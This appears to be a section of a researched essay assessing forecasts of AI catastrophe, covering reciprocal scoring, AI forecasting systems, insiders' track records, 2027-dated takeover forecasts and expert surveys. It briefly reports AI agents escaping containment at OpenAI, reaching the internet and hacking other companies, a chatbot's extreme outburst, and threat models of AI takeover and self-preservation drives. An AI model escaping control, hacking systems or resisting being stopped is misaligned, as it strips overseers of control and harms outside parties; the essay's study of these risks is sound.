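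*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses an example to explain why this might produce honest answers. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 and do no work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modeling. No one gains by deviating from the answer the others choose, so they could win without careful work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and all three believe that hard work leads to the same answer, their only way to match her is to do the work too.

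An experiment gave the theory some support. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal or ordinary scoring on questions whose answers would become known. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group that was not rewarded for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 American government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and they converged on a ranking that Karger and colleagues think looks sound in hindsight.

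Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what others will say, so anyone with private evidence scores better by ignoring it, unless they expect the other team to find it too. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will find most things. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This argument doesn't apply to an unreleased model that nobody outside the company can examine. Insiders therefore have a reason to leave out their private evidence, which is the most useful thing they have to offer.

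In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to be less worried. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, as measured by reciprocal scores, the median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, these results support the lower estimates.

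Hadshar cautions that the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts' views, and that the superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Many superforecasters know one another and have spent years discussing forecasts, so they may just have known what their friends would say. The top fifth of AI experts also included only five people.

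The theory's assumptions look weakest for AI extinction, where the method is most needed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth when there is so little evidence to study. They also expect future participants to start from the first tournament's published medians, since those are now the easiest guess at what everyone else will say. Forecasts in a later tournament could then agree much more closely even if nobody had learned anything.

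### AI forecasters

Having a person answer a thousand questions about unlikely events is expensive and exhausting. AI systems can answer them cheaply, and by 2026 they had become good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had matched superforecasters by July on the institute's standing test of forecasting ability. The comparison is a little uncertain because the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024. In a more direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That is effectively a tie, although four of the professionals individually outscored every AI.

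In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing disaster forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which puts the same questions to four leading models and takes the median of their answers. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the exercise runs weekly, and each model does its own web research before giving a probability and a short list of reasons. The table compares the launch figures for a catastrophe caused by AI with the 2022 tournament medians.

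| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In October Harford reported the models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, with 8.5% by 2050 for a catastrophe from any cause. The 8.5% figure matches the one at launch, but the AI figure is lower than the original 6%, perhaps because of a weekly update. The individual models' estimates on the 2050 question ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute's current panel of human experts gave 2%.

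The models' medians are very close to those of the AI experts in 2022. The models may have derived similar estimates from the evidence, or they may have copied the experts' figures, since the tournament results are easy to find online and the models search for information before answering. If they copied the figures, their agreement adds nothing to the experts' estimates. The models can also pick up errors from published summaries. The institute's launch post describes Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades, although he had spoken of things going "really, really badly" and set no deadline.

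The models' good record also comes from ordinary questions. Alexander, after talking to the institute's researchers, lists areas where the models' skill is weak or untested. About a year earlier, models had done significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The Outlook relies on such questions when it estimates that faster AI progress over six months would raise the risk of catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. Like people, AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI. The researchers are testing whether models understand cause and effect by having them forecast a computer strategy game, which an experimenter can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

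The Outlook should become easier to judge with time because it also covers smaller harms, such as incidents that kill 100,000 people or do $220 billion of damage. Harford sees this as one of its advantages, since people can observe smaller losses and perhaps learn from them about larger ones. A handful of such incidents would not be enough to separate F from G. But organizers could ask several models to forecast the same few thousand unlikely events in finance, politics and the weather that would be settled within months, and find out which models exaggerate small probabilities. If the model that gave 7.5% for 2050 exaggerated them, a listener would have good reason to discount that figure. Even if it forecast them accurately, the listener would still have to decide whether skill with unlikely bankruptcies and storms extends to a catastrophe caused by AI.

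## How AI insiders' checkable predictions turned out

Insiders make three kinds of claims about AI: what AI systems will be able to do (capability), how fast people will use them and with what results (adoption), and whether humans will lose control of them (control). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) divides these more finely, with separate timelines for when a system would exist, change the physical world, pass the point where human decisions still matter, visibly take over, and kill everyone. Insiders have a long track record on capability claims, a shorter one on adoption, and hardly any on control.

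### Why earlier AI experts did badly

For most of the field's history, AI experts predicted its future poorly. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline for AI. The standard deviation was 26 years for the experts' dates and 27 years for the non-experts'. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they made their predictions, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

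Anyone who judged AI predictions by credentials in the 1950s would have been misled. Four eminent scientists, including Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky, proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College for the summer of 1956. They thought ten people could make a "significant advance" in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves, but it took decades. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that the optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues concede that by any reasonable measure the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus. But Dreyfus also thought computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, which today's models handle routinely.

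Research on expertise suggests why this happened. Experts judge well when a task repeats, when they soon learn whether they were right, and when they can break the problem into parts. Someone in 1970 predicting when human-level AI would arrive had none of these advantages. Forecasters of AI capabilities now have most of them, because companies release new models every few months and many people predict test scores a year ahead. Forecasters of a global loss of control still lack these advantages, as the Dartmouth group did.

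### Hinton, Amodei and LeCun

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. Software can match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting possible cancers in mammograms, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair account of his prediction about what the software could do. But his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on how hospitals would use it, and hospitals that followed that advice would now be short of doctors.

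Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing "essentially all" of it within twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. In October he said that the 90% was now true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Across the whole industry, the share was far below 90%. Google, one of the heaviest users of AI, had said in April that well over 30% of its new code involved AI suggestions its programmers had accepted. So the forecast came true at companies Amodei could observe but not across the industry, which is what one would expect of an insider who generalizes from his own company.

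Even inside Anthropic, the share of code written by AI exaggerates the effect on productivity. When the company later surveyed its technical staff, the median respondent reported only a doubling of coding output. A 2025 randomized trial by METR, the model-testing organization, also clearly supported outsiders who doubted the productivity claims. Experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted that they would finish almost 40% faster.

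Yann LeCun underestimated language models in January 2022. He argued that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a language model would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". By 2023 OpenAI's chatbots answered such questions correctly. But LeCun was right about how models would be trained. In 2016, when much of the field was excited about reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), he said machines would learn most of what they know by predicting unlabeled data, which is largely how companies now train language models.

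People remember these predictions partly because they went wrong, so their success rate isn't representative. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review, provides a better measure because it grades every forecast it makes. It counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 year-ahead forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Because those forecasts carried no probabilities, we can't tell whether they were long shots, for which 48% would be excellent, or near certainties, for which it would be poor.

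### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests on "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that in 2025 the essay read as "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the intervening years. Alexander was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, but anyone can check the essay's specific claims. Some developments came earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was beating most human players in late 2022. AI had not transformed propaganda by 2025 on the scale he described. OpenAI hired him a year after the essay appeared, and he left in 2024.

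Kokotajlo's next forecast was more exact. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later, and many readers mistook 2027 for the date they expected. In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

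| Claim for 2025 | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | capability | 74.5%, from a starting point of 72% |
| AI agents on sale as personal assistants, but struggling to win wide use | adoption | correct |
| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company | adoption | about $20 billion |
| a $500 billion valuation in June | adoption | reached by October |
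| the leader three to nine months ahead of its rivals | capability | zero to two months among the top American companies |
| no unprompted misbehavior as extreme as in 2023 and 2024 | control | doubtful: xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July |

Overall, the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Forecasters who grade themselves deserve some suspicion. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, the predictions turned out surprisingly good, but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate. The AI Futures Project did better, choosing to report about 65% when averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% or 84%. It was more generous to itself on the length of coding tasks that models can complete. Progress there ran at 104% of the pace the group had intended to predict, but at 66% of the pace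 on its published graph, which contained an error and was all that readers had in April 2025.

At 65% of the scenario's speed, AI research would be automated between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group's estimate was about a year later when it allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. In a note added to the same post, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, based on data up to July 2026.

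### The revision of November 2026

That autumn Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone had sped progress up 1.7 times, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

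The update's authors all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only an even chance of it arriving before 2029.

The group's dates had already moved in both directions. They moved later during 2025, and then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt "somewhat more confident". Revising in both directions is a good sign, but a date that can shift by years in a few months needs wide margins of error. The group also could not establish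 why its model had gone wrong.

Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The update names this report as its biggest single source, so a listener who adopts its dates is mostly deferring to METR.

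The same report was evidence against some skeptics, including several economists who had argued that AI could not speed up AI research much because researchers would still have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the observed doubling rules out the strong form of that view, though computing power could still become a bottleneck later. He greatly changed his estimate of when AI will fully automate AI research, but only moderately changed his estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion is to follow. Mowshowitz, who is seriously worried about AI, still puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

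### A survey of 421 forecasters

Kokotajlo's group is small and well known, and its record could be partly luck. AI Digest surveyed a larger group with similar opinions, asking them to forecast 2025. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

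| Question | Known when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
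| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted capabilities well. Their median forecast was almost exact on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. They did worse on adoption, expecting far more public concern than there was and about half the actual revenue. The survey had given them an out-of-date revenue figure to start from, but Epoch AI calculates that the best guess from a current figure would still have been more than a third too low.

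Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger its models posed. The company dropped one category, persuasion, and raised the other three. The median forecasts for those were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are very little evidence, and a company raising its own danger rating is not the same as an accident happening. But these were the closest the survey came to asking about danger, and the forecasters didn't show the skill on them that they had shown on other questions.

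People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast test scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of accurate forecasts therefore did not show which group had the better view of the following decade.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky's past errors have caused more argument than anyone else's. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who studied AI governance at Oxford, published "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates". Yudkowsky had recently written as if catastrophe were nearly certain, and Garfinkel thought many readers were deferring to Yudkowsky without looking at his record. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI beyond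 human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that one project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world without much computing power.

Yudkowsky and his supporters replied that he was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast and had publicly disowned his early views years before Garfinkel wrote. They also objected that a list of his errors leaves out his successes, especially taking advanced AI seriously when almost nobody else did. Both points have some merit. Deciding whom to trust requires comparing records, and most of Yudkowsky's critics had made no forecasts in 1999 that anyone could grade.

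A forecaster's past errors should count against a current estimate to the extent that the same habit of thought could have produced both. So Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is relevant even though he was young when he made it, because it predicted that a technology would arrive soon and suddenly and cause extinction by default, as his later warning about AI did. His 2008 debate with Hanson has had a mixed outcome. Frontier models took enormous computing power, and the leading companies are within a couple of months of one another, as Hanson's side would have expected. But AI is also speeding up AI research, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind.

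Yudkowsky also did better on a more recent prediction. In late 2021 he put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more, while Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put it at 8%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result favors Yudkowsky by only about 2 to 1, but it concerned the speed of progress, one of their main disagreements.

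A commenter on Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 analysis, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, argued that people in the effective altruism movement habitually publish AI probabilities that are too low. The commenter gave as an example Holden Karnofsky's 2016 estimate that transformative AI had a probability of "at least 10%" within 20 years. Progress since then suggests that 10% was too low, although the forecast runs until 2036 and "at least" allows for any higher figure.

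All this justifies discounting Yudkowsky's near certainty and his dates more than his general expectation of fast progress. Waiting can't test his best-known claim, which is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and which sets no date for that happening. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) looks back on the first year of the book of the same name. Nobody built superintelligence in that year, so the year provides no evidence for or against the book's claim.

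### From capability to control

A good record of predicting AI capabilities mostly supports an insider's estimate of when powerful AI will arrive, which is only one component of a catastrophe forecast. Someone who already gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within the forecast period can at most double their estimate of catastrophe by becoming certain that it will, unless they also change their mind about whether it can be controlled. If they had started at 5%, their estimate could rise by a factor of up to 20. Insiders' success with capabilities should therefore matter most to people who doubted that the technology was coming.

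Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), she calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her record is a reason to take the extrapolation seriously. It gives much less reason to trust her views on what a superintelligence would do, since none of the survey's questions depended on that. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-range risk.

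Insiders' claims about losing control of AI have been partly tested. Many had long expected capable agents to pursue goals their developers did not intend, and in 2026 some did. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that Christiano told a Toronto audience in November that the field had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". The forecast in *AI 2027* for misbehavior in 2025 was, if anything, too optimistic. This record favors the insiders over anyone who thought that models would simply do as they were told. But it covers only the early steps of a loss of control, so it doesn't test claims about later ones, such as whether people could stop a much more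 capable system that was trying to prevent them.

### Forecasts that fall due in 2027

Several insiders have made forecasts with deadlines of a year or less. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports two by Christiano. *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes the X post in which Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, made his. Amodei made his in a September essay, which *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) summarizes. LeCun made his in a podcast interview.

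| Speaker | Made | Forecast | Probability | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | March 2025 | scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI | "absolutely no way" that it will | March 2027 |
| Dario Amodei | September 2026 | AI could take over the whole internet | none given | March to September 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | superintelligence, unless the industry slows down | "maybe a 1/3 chance" | November 2027 |
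| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | an AI takeover | nearer 10% than 1% | November 2027 |
| Buck Shlegeris | November 2026 | misaligned AI stops people "going about life normally" | "maybe 20%" | November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | a superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | likely | end of 2027 |

Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within the year at one-third and the chance of takeover in that time at 10%. If a takeover would require superintelligence, dividing 10% by one-third gives about a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives within the year. Someone can accept his one-third, on which he has relevant knowledge, and still dispute the 30%.

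Christiano's estimate has also risen quickly. Dellinger notes that in September Christiano gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year. Going from 4% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Someone who trusts Christiano's reading of new evidence more than his starting point could multiply their own odds by the same amount, which would raise an estimate of 0.5% to about 1.3%. That increase would be too large for anyone who had already taken account of the developments he cites, the autumn's mathematical results and the METR report. It may be too large anyway, because "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is only a rough order of magnitude.

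The capability forecasts will be more useful to score than the takeover forecasts. If nobody loses control of AI by November 2027, the result will favor someone who gave a takeover a 0.1% chance over Christiano by only 1.1 to 1. For the superhuman researcher, suppose the AI Futures Project's "likely" means 60% and a skeptic gives it 5%. If it arrives, the result favors the AI Futures Project by 12 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result favors the skeptic by about 2.4 to 1.

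Both sides will need to agree on whether each prediction came true. The AI Futures Project's milestone depends on which staff a company would hypothetically prefer to lose, which outsiders cannot observe, and its forecast no longer applies if developers deliberately slow down. Amodei said only what "could" happen, so the internet running normally would not prove him wrong. Setting the grading rules early is one way to avoid such disputes. *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that freely downloadable models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge, and it lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

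## Surveys, selection and incentives: who gives the estimates and why

The insiders whose estimates reach the news are a small group, and nobody chose them to represent the people who build or study AI. Surveys cover more people and use the same question for everyone, but their results still depend on who replies and how the organizers phrase the question.

### What larger groups answer

Grace, Stewart and colleagues describe the best-known survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and offered $50 for a reply. They received 2,778 responses (15%), and randomly gave each person one of three questions about extinction.

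The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of a few hundred computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry staff. The organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed their attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives results for an audience at Harvard University.

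| Group | Date | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI authors | October 2023 | AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", no deadline | 5% |
| 655 AI authors | October 2023 | the same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI authors | October 2023 | the same, through human inability to control AI, no deadline | 10% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
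| 59 safety leaders | February 2026 | human extinction or permanent disempowerment, before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard event audience | published March 2026 | adapted from the first question above | in the 40–60% range |

The AI authors' median estimate of 5% has hardly changed in years. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, gives 5% as the median in 2016 and for most wordings of the question in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the respondents' collective date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their estimate of the chance of extinction did not change. These results are compatible, since two of the three extinction questions set no deadline. But people may also write 5% to mean a small chance that deserves attention.

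AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, so the figure people still quote is more than three years old. The same respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. Their opinions may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% had preferred slower progress and 38% faster. The two surveys asked different questions, though, and neither question measured how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

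LEAP's figures are conditional on the pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. Someone who thought the two equally likely would arrive at roughly 6% by 2100, though averaging medians is only approximate and actual progress may fall between the two scenarios.

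Events since June favor the faster end. In the panel's first surveys, in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An OpenAI model solved one in October 2026. But machines matching the best humans at physical work by 2030 is a demanding condition, so it would be misleading to quote the 10% as the panel's unconditional forecast.

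The panel also forecast smaller disasters, and people will be able to check those forecasts. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance, by the experts' estimate, that it happens by 2031, or about 16% overall. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of the experts expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

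The safety leaders' 25% is an estimate for a much broader question than Hubinger's 10%. It covers every cause, not only AI, and includes futures in which people survive without power. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and saw most of the danger in disempowerment. Another expected extinction mainly from events such as a nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. The respondents attend the same meetings, but their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

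### Why experts disagree

Severin Field tried to find out why the estimates vary. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* he emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. He asked how far they agreed with various statements and how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and ordinary machine learning, but he did not ask for a probability.

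The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its owners could always turn off, and tended to want powerful AI sooner. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. About 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so they disagreed more about how AI will behave than about whether the subject deserves attention.

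The respondents who were least concerned also knew the least about safety research. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Field concludes that explaining such concepts better should come first. He may be right, but his data fit another explanation equally well, which is that people who are already worried read about safety and people who think the worry is silly don't. Knowing a community's vocabulary may show only that someone has spent time in it. The safety researchers were slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine-learning concepts.

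### How the wording changes the answer

The answers to the three questions that Grace and colleagues asked were inconsistent. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI was 10%, against 5% for the general question, and the mean was 19.4%, against 16.2%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each question, but they were assigned at random, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of that size, and the medians had differed in the same way in 2022. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

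Date estimates were even less stable. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For every *occupation*, the corresponding date was 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same and the respondents came from the same pool.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among the public in a test it published in 2023. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The format and the examples changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

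Neither answer is a good guide to what people believed beforehand. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a 1-in-13,000 chance of extinction over 77 years. Humans are more widespread than most mammals, but they also face nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so an estimate a thousand times lower probably reflects the lightning example more than any thought about extinction.

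AI Impacts doubts that this effect explains the AI authors' 5%. A researcher who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. These are good arguments against a rounding error but weaker ones against anchoring, because a scale from 0 to 100 can raise an answer to 5% just as a lightning statistic can lower it. AI Impacts knows of only one case in which researchers have observed the effect, and Grace and colleagues accept that a smaller version might apply to their respondents.

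Answers to questions that don't ask for a number are even harder to interpret. In October 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the 2022 tournament study, members of the public gave a median probability of 2% for extinction by AI by 2100. Opinion may have changed between the two, but choosing "somewhat likely" also commits a person to much less than giving a number does.

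*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the Centre for Responsible Innovation at University College London, describes a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries said in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3% put existential risk first. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here, so the 3% figure doesn't show that the other researchers are unconcerned about existential risk. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

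Even careful organizers can misdescribe their own question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average LEAP expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality.

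A predicted vote share can differ completely from a probability. One expert might be certain that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone chooses it. Both would answer 23%, although the first is sure that most of the panel won't choose "rapid". The institute revised its report. Another critic, commenting on titotal's post, objected that the "slow" scenario itself assumed a lot of progress, which might have led respondents to expect more. The 2026 catastrophe figures don't have the vote-share problem, but using the 23% to weight them, which gives about 4% by 2100, would treat a predicted vote share as a probability.

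### Who ends up giving an estimate

Survey estimates leave out people who decline to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Scientific American). If many skeptics did the same, the published estimates are too high.

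AI Impacts has looked for this bias more carefully than most survey organizers do. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. The median estimate among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought was 5%, the same as everyone else's, so campaigners can't have produced it. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher estimates, which biases the result downward. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates.

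This evidence rules out a massive bias, but a modest one could still move the median. About 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If 17.5% of researchers who hold that view replied, and 12.5% of those who don't, the true share would be just under half and the median would fall below 5%. Response rates do differ this much between groups. Women, for example, replied at about two-thirds of the average rate.

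The finding that a large minority is seriously worried is much more robust. About 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If the true share were only 10%, about 57% of the worried researchers would have had to reply, compared with about 10% of the others.

Recruitment matters more when people volunteer, as most of the 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* did. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level machines, about twice the share among the AI authors on a very similar question. The Harvard audience's median was around ten times that of the AI authors. The surveys were held at different times, and the Harvard organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to their question, but most of the difference probably comes from who took part.

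People who fear AI are also more likely to take a job in safety research, which raises the average estimate there. Field found a large gap between safety researchers and people in industry when he asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the people in industry averaged 3.57. But he surveyed only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, and we can't tell from a gap between two groups whether the worry or the job came first.

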